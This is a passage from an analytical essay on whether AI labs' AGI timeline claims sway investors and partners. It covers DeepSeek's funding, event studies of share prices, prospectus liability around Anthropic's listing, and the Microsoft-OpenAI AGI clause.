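In 2024, Liang said DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money. In May 2026, it completed its first outside funding round, raising 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), 40% of it from Liang, according to The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising money. Gordon, citing the Financial Times, said DeepSeek raised money because it needed a higher valuation to keep its researchers from leaving for rivals. By October, DeepSeek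 had raised $15 billion and was planning to list its shares in Shanghai, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Warum OpenAI und Anthropic, wenn man DeepSeek haben kann?* (2026).

Claims that money is a barrier to building AGI therefore look more plausible than they did in January 2025. DeepSeek, which had seemed to refute them, was now raising billions of dollars, though much less than the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May 2026 alone.

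The Low Down also published parts of what appears to be a leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors in May. DeepSeek has not confirmed it. If it is genuine, it offers a rare look at what a laboratory's founder tells investors about AGI in private. Liang considered continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training, to be the main obstacle to AGI. According to the transcript, when an investor asked him for a timeline for solving it, he gave no date and said that nobody had yet found a method that worked.

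Liang saw no limit to what larger language models could do, and thought the fastest route to AGI was to build models that help DeepSeek develop the next ones. But he expected AGI to arrive without a "critical point", and he told people about to invest in DeepSeek that companies like his could not take most of the profits from AI, which was nearly the opposite of what Anthropic had told its investors in 2023.

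Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek told prospective investors in July 2026 that it was suspending its second funding round, days after private remarks attributed to Liang about US-China competition went viral. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

DeepSeek's next model, V5, should test the claim in Amodei's essay that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones any time soon. DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). If V5 comes close to the best American models, export controls will look like a much weaker barrier in the last year of the period when Amodei thought they would matter most.

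## Do AGI claims win investors back after a rival's release?

Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the day after Altman responded to DeepSeek's R1 by promising better models. His posts may have helped, but some investors would have bought after a 17% fall whatever he wrote. It is also hard to separate the effect of a company's statement from other causes in three other cases where a company spoke soon after a rival's release.

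### OpenAI's preview of o3

In December 2024, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 11th and its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on the 19th. OpenAI previewed o3 the next day. Altman called it the beginning of the next phase of AI but gave no date for AGI. The model scored 87.5% on the first version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, using a huge amount of computing power. François Chollet, who created the test, wrote that he didn't think o3 was AGI.

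Google's release the day before could at most have affected how OpenAI presented the preview, because OpenAI had announced a series of twelve daily launches at the start of the month and the test's organisers had already tried the model.

OpenAI released o3 to customers on 16 April 2025, almost four months after previewing it. The released version differed from the previewed one and scored 53% on the same test at its medium setting. The preannouncement was therefore accurate about the direction of progress but overstated the product's performance.

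Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and at $300 billion at the end of March 2025, in a round led by SoftBank. The o3 preview, *Reflections*, the DeepSeek shock, a huge data-centre project with SoftBank and a large rise in ChatGPT users all came between the two valuations. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much each contributed to the $143 billion increase.

### The "code red" after Gemini 3

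Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best models on many tests. Shares in SoftBank, by then one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell about 10% on 25 November.

On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo that soon leaked. He told staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and he postponed work on advertising and shopping agents. He also said that a forthcoming model beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. This was a claim to be ahead, but about a product that customers could try within days.

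OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 mainly with a product, GPT-5.2, which it released on 11 December. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said the company had been working on the model for months, so the memo could have affected its timing but not much else. Altman turned to AGI a week after the release, when he suggested in a podcast interview that it might already have gone by without much fuss.

In February 2026, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, up from $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale. Gemini 3's release had clearly not driven investors away for long. But Amazon and Nvidia sell computing power to OpenAI, which gave them a reason to invest that had little to do with Altman's podcast remarks.

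### Astra, Fable and Anthropic's listing

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's Brockman claimed that AGI had arrived. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that Astra gave OpenAI the state-of-the-art model for the first time in about a year.

On Tuesday 8 September, shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, rose 15%, and SoftBank's rose 2%. Luria thought investors were responding to Astra. However, Astra and Brockman's claim had been public since Thursday, and the stock market was open on Friday. Either investors took until after the Labor Day weekend to react, or something else moved CoreWeave's shares on Tuesday.

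Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this weak for a company that had been growing much faster. He blamed the quality of Anthropic's recent models compared with those of its rivals, and added that Astra was impressive. When the revenue figure came out, prediction markets' estimate of Anthropic's value fell by about 4%.

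Anthropic answered by releasing a model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. By 17 November the research group Epoch AI rated OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. They closed the first day up 17%, fell below $83 within a week, and were about 45% above the offer price on 4 December. A claim about AGI would have to move the price a great deal to stand out from these swings.

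### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of news from ordinary swings. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, using a period before the news. They then subtract this expected movement from what happened on the day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the shares normally follow the market, and α is their average daily gain or loss apart from it. Suppose a chip maker's β is 1.5 and its α is zero. If the market rises 1% on the day of an AGI claim and the chip maker's shares fall 2%, the abnormal return is −3.5%.

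A single abnormal return is weak evidence, because share prices also move for no obvious reason. If these shares typically stray 2.5% from their expected return on an ordinary day, a single claim would need an effect of about 5% to be convincing. Averaging over many events removes most of this noise. With 149 similar events, the average typically strays by 2.5 ÷ √149, or about 0.2%, so an effect of 0.5% would be detectable.

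The method assumes that investors react quickly, that they did not expect the news, and that nothing else important happened at the same time. The last assumption often fails for AI companies. Oracle, which had a huge contract to supply OpenAI with computing power, had published disappointing results the evening before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and its shares fell about 11% on the day of the release.

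### When Huang declared that AGI had arrived

Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Jensen Huang wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI. They had fallen 0.3% after he made a similar claim on a podcast in March. Roytburg concluded that investors either didn't believe him or had already included AGI in the share price.

There are other explanations. Luria told her that traders sell Nvidia's shares to raise money for shares like CoreWeave's. Huang was also describing a model that anyone could already try. Calling it AGI gave investors no new information about what it could do, so even those who agreed with him had no reason to buy. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but his September post didn't mention this test.

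Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argued that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) are a cleaner measure of investors' belief in AGI than share prices. He expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to add roughly a percentage point to real rates. If investors believed the forecasts of 5% or 10% growth that he attributes to Altman and Amodei, real rates would be near 10%.

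Higher rates also make future profits worth less today. A company that will earn $10 billion a year forever is worth $200 billion at a discount rate of 5%, but $125 billion at 8%. Its profits would have to rise by 60% to keep its value unchanged. As Halperin pointed out to Roytburg, the arrival of AGI could therefore cause Nvidia's shares to fall.

Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributed some of this to spending on data centres, but Astra added little. He also cited work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. He thought this suggested the releases had disappointed the market.

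Another possible explanation is that investors who think a new model makes the world more dangerous may buy Treasury bonds for safety, which would also push yields down. The result concerns released models, and if those don't raise interest rates, a chief executive's prediction is unlikely to.

### What announcements do to share prices

Ordinary companies provide far more data. *How broadly do product preannouncement performance effects generalize?* (2019), an event study of preannouncements reported in The Wall Street Journal, found that share prices rose when companies announced future products of any type. So investors do respond to promises, at least when the promise concerns something a company normally sells.

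Mishra and Dalman (2023) studied 149 product announcements that had followed a preannouncement within the previous year. They classed 78 of the preannouncements as costly and 71 as costless. emlyon's *Companies, when to fanfare in product announcements?*, an article about the research, gives Netflix's 2011 deal to pay $1 billion for streaming rights as an example of a costly preannouncement. Coca-Cola's 2005 statement that it would add new flavours, with no further details, was costless.

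When a company finally announced a product, investors didn't react if its preannouncement had been costly, but the share price rose if it had been costless. Mishra and Dalman argue that investors already expected the product in the first case and were pleasantly surprised by it in the second.

Suppose a product would add $10 billion to a company's value. If a costly preannouncement convinces investors that the product is 95% likely to arrive, the launch itself adds only $0.5 billion. If vague talk leaves them thinking it is 40% likely, the launch adds $6 billion. The company ends up worth the same in both cases, but with vague talk, most of the gain comes only at launch.

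Laboratories under pressure may release models because investors who give little weight to claims like "we know how to build AGI" can still be impressed by a working system. A laboratory that needs to win investors back quickly therefore gains more from releasing a model than from making such a claim.

The study included only preannouncements that led to a product, so it can't show what happens when a promise fails. The costless and costly preannouncements may also have involved different kinds of products, since the researchers identified the first group by phrases such as "minor changes" and the second by phrases such as "development cost".

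### Companies that talk about AI without hiring for it

*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compares what 721 listed US companies said about their own AI investments in earnings calls between 2016 and mid-2024 with the share of their jobs that involved AI. Companies that talked more about AI tended to have more AI staff. But when a company started talking more about AI, it did not go on to hire more AI staff over the next two years, although before 2019 it usually had.

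Share prices rose slightly more around an earnings call when managers talked more about AI, but AI hiring had no immediate effect. Companies that talked about AI but then had no AI staff for a year had worse returns over the following 270 and 360 days. Investors seem to have rewarded the talk before discovering that these companies hadn't backed it up.

The immediate reward was small. Li puts it at about 0.25 basis points for a typical increase in AI talk, or $25 on a $1 million holding, though this may be a misprint for percentage points, which would make it $2,500. After ChatGPT came out, chief executives with the most to gain from a higher share price increased their AI talk sharply compared with those who had little to gain, but their companies' AI hiring hardly changed.

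Mutual funds that focus on AI were harder to impress. They were more likely to hold companies with many AI staff, and the small benefit of talking about AI disappeared when a company had no AI staff.

These results apply only loosely to OpenAI or Anthropic. Li excluded information and technology companies to study firms that use AI rather than sell it. He also counted statements about current investment, whereas timeline claims are about the future. If investors took most of a year to penalise empty talk they could check, they might take much longer to penalise a false AGI claim.

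### Companies without a share price

Until Anthropic listed in November 2026, neither it nor OpenAI had a daily share price. An event study needs a price just before an AGI claim and another just after it, but a private company may have only two prices in a year. Investors set those prices in funding rounds, which the company negotiates over weeks and usually announces when things are going well. By the time a round is announced, the investors have seen confidential accounts and perhaps unreleased models.

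Anthropic's rise in early 2026 shows how misleading such valuations can be. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. Early in May, its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Many people would call such a model AGI, so his forecast amounts to an AGI timeline claim. Anthropic completed its funding round the same month. Fortune (2026) described demand for its shares as relentless.

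But its annualised revenue had also grown, from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. Investors had paid about 27 times revenue in February, and by May they paid 20.5 times, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Revenue growth was more than enough to explain the higher valuation, so Clark's forecast need not have contributed anything. Still, investors might have paid even less per dollar of revenue without it.

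Researchers can look for substitutes, such as the prices investors pay for existing shares in private companies, or prediction markets on what a company will be worth when it lists. These prices change more often, but a few eager buyers can move them. Share prices for SoftBank and CoreWeave partly reflect news about OpenAI, but also worries about debt, interest rates and the companies' other businesses.

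### What changes when a laboratory lists its shares

A stock market listing makes a company's claims easier to study and changes its legal liability for false ones. Fraud law already covers private companies, but an investor who sues one under the main federal rule generally has to prove that it made a false statement deliberately or recklessly, which is very hard when the statement is a forecast.

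The rules are stricter for a prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling them shares. If an important statement in it is false or misleading, buyers can recover money from the company even if everyone involved was honest. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have reason to remove a bold claim even if the chief executive likes it.

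Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its main offering. If a false claim in the prospectus caused the shares to fall $10 below the offer price, buyers could lose up to $9.8 billion. With a one-in-three chance of losing a lawsuit over those losses, Anthropic would face an expected penalty of about $3.3 billion. In the earlier entry example, an expected penalty above $3 billion was enough to stop a leader from bluffing.

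Opinions get more protection. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. A company that said "We believe that AGI will arrive by 2028" could therefore get into trouble if it left out strong contrary evidence from its own researchers, even if its chief executive sincerely believed the claim.

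In 1995, the US Congress created a separate safe harbour for forward-looking statements. It protects a listed company if the company accompanies a forecast with meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings. Courts may still take specific warnings into account, but a company has less protection during its offering than it will have once listed.

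| | Private company | Initial public offering | Listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What investors must usually prove | Deliberate or reckless deception | For the prospectus, only an important false or misleading statement | Deliberate or reckless deception |
| Safe harbour for forecasts | No | No | Yes, with conditions |
| Evidence of investors' losses | Occasional funding rounds | Offer price and later share price | Daily share price |

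A false AGI claim is riskiest in the prospectus. After the listing, a chief executive who adds suitable warnings can again make bold predictions fairly safely, although a sudden fall in the share price gives investors clear evidence of their losses.

Companies also have to limit their publicity around an offering so that they don't promote the shares outside the prospectus. When Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June, it published a few sentences under a rule that allows only basic facts. Its notice of the public filing on 26 October was also brief and limited to basic facts. A company preparing to list can keep publishing its usual factual information for customers, but the exemption that allows this doesn't cover forecasts.

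In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's public offering. Google added the interview to its prospectus, which made the company responsible for what the founders had said. The same could happen to an AI laboratory if its leaders gave an interview about AGI shortly before its offering.

These limits complicate any comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI could announce an AGI era at a press briefing, but a similar announcement from Anthropic would have been legally risky. Anthropic's silence would therefore give a rival little evidence of how close Anthropic thought it was to AGI.

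### AGI in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company's purpose is the responsible development of "advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The cover doesn't use the term AGI, which may reflect Amodei's long-standing preference for other terms as much as legal advice.

The bolder claim appears as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz concluded that this is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do it. Anthropic had used a similar argument as a reason to invest in its 2023 pitch deck, but in the prospectus it also had to present it as a risk to investors.

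Anthropic's IPO filing gives no year for AGI in the passages that deal most directly with the pace of progress. According to Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the filing don't include a date for AGI either, and he is unlikely to have overlooked one.

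In May, Clark named 2028. In June, days after submitting the draft, Anthropic published an essay, *When AI builds itself*, whose timeline dates "closing the loop" to "20XX?". Lawyers may have asked for the question mark, or Clark may have been giving his personal view and Anthropic's researchers may not agree on a year. The essay does show that a company can keep discussing such technology in public while it prepares to list.

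Anthropic was much more open about the dangers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models do more and more of its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

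Warning investors about a risk makes it harder for them to sue if it happens, so lawyers have good reason to include even remote risks. These warnings are therefore not costly signals of how powerful Anthropic thinks its models will become. The State of AI, a website, pointed out that strong language about extinction risk would give hostile lawyers and senators something to quote, while mild language would contradict what Anthropic's own staff had said in public. When employees speak freely about AI, their company has less room to change its story in a prospectus.

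The investors who commented on Anthropic's IPO filing mostly discussed the business. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that Tomasz Tunguz of Theory Ventures said fast growth at high margins supported a very high valuation, while $637 billion of computing commitments and no guarantee of loyal customers weighed against it. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, had also tied Anthropic's $965 billion valuation to margins and revenue in 2030.

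An investor could learn more about Anthropic's expectations from those commitments than from its language. Some require minimum payments whether or not customers want the computing power, so they would hurt Anthropic far more than its language would if its optimism were wrong. The commitments are still weaker evidence than they look, because either side can cancel a SpaceX deal worth up to $120.5 billion with 90 days' notice, and the computing power from the other deals would be useful even without AGI.

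## Do AGI claims reassure partners or alarm them?

Companies that rent computing power to a laboratory order chips and build data centres years before the laboratory pays to use them. If the laboratory falls behind its rivals in the meantime, these companies may struggle to find another customer for the capacity. A claim that the laboratory is close to AGI can reassure them that it will still be at the frontier when the data centres open.

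But a partner can also lose if the laboratory succeeds, because a laboratory with AGI might no longer need its partner or might compete with it. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), OpenAI advised its first investors in a 2018 term sheet to think of their money as a donation, since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". AGI also threatened Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, because of the terms of their contract.

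### What persuaded Microsoft to invest

Court documents from Musk's lawsuit show how Microsoft's executives discussed OpenAI in private. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of these documents. The documents are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his case.

In August 2017, Altman asked Microsoft for computing power to train AI systems to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. He told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that this would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the cost and refused. A few months later, Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had not seen "any immediate breakthrough in AGI" when he visited OpenAI a year earlier. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was more worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff".

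Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In the announcement, Altman called the creation of AGI the most important technological development in human history. Microsoft's executives gave one another more ordinary reasons. Scott had compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's and "got very, very worried". Nadella later testified that he and Scott thought OpenAI's work on large language models was the most promising approach. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling OpenAI cloud computing than from its capped return on the investment.

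So a rival's progress seems to have influenced Microsoft more than anything OpenAI said about AGI. By 2022, Microsoft also wanted revenue. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach a revenue target, which her notes put at $100 million, for Microsoft to keep investing.

### A partnership with an end date nobody knew

When OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft in July 2019, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this announcement and follows the AGI clause through later ones. The contract became public only during the Musk v. Altman trial. It defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

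That definition works well enough in a charter, but it is a risky basis for a contract worth billions, because reasonable people could disagree for years about whether a system outperforms humans at "most" valuable work. The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly added the $100 billion profit test. According to The Information's report, which Willison quotes, the figure came from the maximum total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

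The financial test therefore had little to do with intelligence. OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until OpenAI's systems were capable of earning Microsoft its full return. The companies could still have disagreed about when that point was reached, because the systems only needed the "ability" to generate the profits, and OpenAI could have argued that they had it well before the money arrived.

Until October 2025, OpenAI also had the sole right to determine when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it might do so prematurely (Fortune, 2025). Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost. Willison describes the clause as cancelling its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, while GeekWire says it would have cut Microsoft off from future models. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits GeekWire's narrower version better. Even that would have hurt Microsoft, which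 had invested more than $13 billion and built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models, because customers would not have been satisfied with old models for long.

Microsoft benefited most if OpenAI stayed ahead of its competitors without quite reaching AGI. A claim that AGI was five years away was good for Microsoft because it suggested there would be better models to sell, but a formal declaration that AGI had arrived would have hurt the company badly.

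### Nadella's objection

In February 2025, about six weeks after Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-declared AGI milestones were "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He wanted to judge AI by economic growth instead. The Decoder reported that he pointed to growth of about 2% in developed countries as a sign that AI had not yet transformed the economy.

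Nadella's argument that AGI declarations were worthless suited Microsoft, because OpenAI could end some of Microsoft's rights by making one. His test would also have been much harder to pass than a benchmark. A laboratory can improve a model's score in months, but a change in countries' growth rates takes years to show up in the statistics. His statement could also have helped Microsoft if the companies had gone to court over a declaration.

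However, Nadella's scepticism may well have been sincere. Microsoft's executives had doubted OpenAI's progress towards AGI since at least 2018, before they had a contract to protect. He was still sceptical when he returned to Patel's podcast later in 2025, after a new agreement had secured Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models. This isn't conclusive, because Microsoft still stood to lose money and exclusive rights if OpenAI reached AGI.

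Microsoft's later actions fit the bargaining explanation rather well. Nadella had objected to laboratories judging for themselves whether they had reached AGI, and eight months later Microsoft got OpenAI to give up its sole right to make that judgement. Microsoft also began pursuing superintelligence of its own, so it had no objection to the goal. Most likely Nadella believed what he said and the contract with OpenAI also gave him a reason to say it in public.

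### How a declaration acquired a price

Microsoft had a strong bargaining position in the 2025 negotiations because OpenAI needed its approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it missed the deadline, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

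Under the new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. It could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to get there before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power.

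AGI still mattered under these terms because Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until it was reached, and OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified it. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts OpenAI's payments at 20% of revenue. OpenAI's revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, so a verified declaration would have saved it at least $4 billion a year, and more as sales grew.

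Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI earns $50 billion a year, pays Microsoft $10 billion of it, and is three years from AGI. If OpenAI could end those payments by declaring AGI today on its own, it would save $30 billion, and that saving would make its declaration hard to believe. If a panel has to agree, and would wrongly accept a premature declaration one time in ten, the expected saving falls to $3 billion. OpenAI might then decide that a public rejection would hurt it more than that.

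Outsiders would have learned much more from a verified declaration of AGI than from any interview with Altman. But in their October announcement, the companies did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, so the public still could not judge how reliable the panel would be.

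The contract also attached consequences only to a formal declaration of AGI. In December 2025, with these terms in force, Altman suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have arrived, which had no consequences for OpenAI under the contract. Its leaders could keep talking loosely about AGI as long as they didn't ask the panel to confirm that it had been reached.

OpenAI's concession to Microsoft reveals more about its expectations than its public statements do. Ten months after Altman's confident blog post, OpenAI agreed that Microsoft could use its post-AGI models until 2032. If OpenAI expected AGI within two or three years, it was giving away several years of access to the most valuable technology in the world. It may have privately expected AGI later than its leaders suggested. Or it may have needed SoftBank's money to reach AGI at all, and preferred sharing AGI to never building it.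 The deadline makes the second explanation quite plausible.

### The terms now in force

The panel never had to rule. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

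| | October 2025 | April 2026, now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Access for developers only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Any cloud, though usually on Microsoft's first |

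*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in late July that Microsoft and OpenAI had revised their partnership again, but Microsoft had already given up its exclusive rights in April. It is unclear whether Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods still depends on AGI. Under the October terms, that access would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's April summary doesn't mention these methods, but Brockman's later remark that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract suggests that the AGI condition has been dropped too.

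The change in payment terms may indicate when OpenAI expected AGI to be verified. Under the October terms, the payments would have ended about two years earlier than under the April terms if the panel had verified AGI in 2028, but about five years later if AGI had taken until 2035. The later OpenAI expected verification, the more it stood to gain from the change.

The deal's terms are not a reliable guide to when AGI will arrive. The companies haven't disclosed the cap, and a low cap could make the new terms cheaper for OpenAI even if AGI were close. OpenAI also gained the right to sell all its products on other clouds, which may be what it wanted most. It had announced a partnership with Amazon two months earlier. According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute that partnership but took no legal action.

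Four months after the clause was removed, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Under the October terms, Microsoft would have had to ask whether his remark was the start of a formal declaration of AGI. By September 2026, Microsoft could treat it as marketing for a model it was also licensed to sell.

### Did Amazon's $35 billion depend on AGI?

A contract can also reward a laboratory for reaching AGI. In February 2026, The Information reported that Amazon was negotiating to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and that $35 billion of it would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or going public. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Standard.

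Amazon's filings two days later confirmed part of it. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that Amazon would invest $15 billion by the end of March and had to invest the other $35 billion once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. That report doesn't mention AGI. The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), refers to a "Mandatory Funding Event", but Amazon blacked out the definition.

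Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Read literally, this concerns deals that end at AGI, as parts of Microsoft's did. It doesn't rule out the condition The Information had described, a payment that AGI would trigger. Still, his answer seemed to deny that condition, and GeekWire took it as a signal that Amazon's deal contained no AGI clause.

The payments don't settle the question either. Amazon had invested the full $50 billion by 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, although OpenAI had not gone public. Amazon gave no reason. It had the right to buy the shares early at any time, and it bought $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after 30 June. If OpenAI had met the secret milestone in the spring, Amazon would have had to buy all the remaining shares within about a week, unless regulators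 held up part of the purchase. The second-quarter purchase was therefore probably voluntary, but the last one could have been voluntary or required.

The listing condition is real, but the AGI condition remains an unconfirmed report. If the AGI condition existed, it would have given OpenAI a reason to claim AGI early and Amazon a reason to insist on a strict definition, much as Microsoft had. The two companies could have agreed far more easily on a milestone based on revenue or computing capacity.

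Amazon's other terms suggest that it wasn't relying on AGI. OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, twice what Amazon was investing, and to use a large amount of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon's obligation to invest the remaining $35 billion would have lapsed if the companies' cloud collaboration had ended. This is close to Hood's reasoning in 2019 that a cloud company can profit from a laboratory that never builds AGI, as long as the laboratory keeps paying for computing power.

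Investors who put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI mostly seem to have attached conditions that a lawyer could check. SoftBank's 2025 funding round depended on OpenAI's corporate restructuring. For the 2026 round, The Information reported that SoftBank and Nvidia would each invest $30 billion in three instalments over the year, and it mentioned an AGI condition only for Amazon.

### Optimism from part-owners

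Partners usually sound confident when they announce a deal. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in a CNBC interview that OpenAI would be "one of the very big winners", and Amazon quoted the interview in its announcement. He was making a prediction about OpenAI's business, which is much safer than predicting a date for AGI.

A partner that owns part of a laboratory profits if AGI claims lead investors to value the laboratory more highly. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, so a 10% rise in OpenAI's valuation would add $13.5 billion to the stake on paper. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) reports that Amazon's net income for the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion from outside its normal operations, mainly from investments. Much of that probably came from Anthropic, whose valuation had more than doubled that spring.

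Nadella's scepticism is more informative than Jassy's praise because Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was talking down a company in which Microsoft had invested billions. Microsoft owned a large part of OpenAI, and he still belittled the milestone that OpenAI was working towards, though he also had the contract to consider.

### What hedging reveals

Partners have also been diversifying. Microsoft invested $5 billion in Anthropic in 2025, according to GeekWire, and had its own frontier models by June 2026, according to Sweezy (2026) in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Dellinger (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*, described the company as setting out to prove that it could achieve superintelligence by itself. Amazon invested $13.7 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic in the same quarter, according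 to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

These companies' hedging suggests that they aren't confident a single laboratory will win, but it doesn't show when, or whether, they expect AGI. A partner that is sure AGI will arrive in 2028 but unsure who will build it should invest in several laboratories. So should a partner that expects no AGI at all and thinks several companies will sell similar models.

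Hedging counts against the claim that one laboratory has an unbeatable lead. If Microsoft had believed that about OpenAI, investing $5 billion in Anthropic and training its own models would have been a waste of money. Nadella made a practical version of this argument in his second interview with Patel, saying he didn't want to build data centres around a single model because one technical breakthrough elsewhere could make the whole investment useless.

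Some of the hedging has other causes. Anthropic and OpenAI both buy enormous amounts of computing power, and a cloud company wants as many such customers as it can get. Microsoft also had a reason to train its own models even if it trusted OpenAI completely, because OpenAI could take its best products to another cloud and, until October 2025, could have cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI. OpenAI's right to declare AGI probably encouraged Microsoft to become a competitor, whereas a claim to be close to AGI would discourage competitors if it worked as a deterrent.

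Microsoft is still far from independent of OpenAI. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported the 70% figure in August 2026, more than a year after Nadella's remarks about benchmark hacking. Even if Microsoft doubts OpenAI's claims about AGI, it may still have to plan its data centres around OpenAI's orders.

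## Do one company's claims push the others to claim more?

Microsoft could respond to OpenAI's claims by investing in other laboratories. A rival laboratory has to decide whether to make its own claim, because investors and job seekers compare what the laboratories' leaders say. If Altman says AGI is five years away and a competitor says ten, the competitor may seem behind even if its models are just as good.

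Escalation happens when one company's claims cause another to make bolder claims than it otherwise would have. Several leaders can bring their predicted dates for AGI forward in the same month without escalation, for example because they have all seen the same impressive result.

### A model of exaggeration

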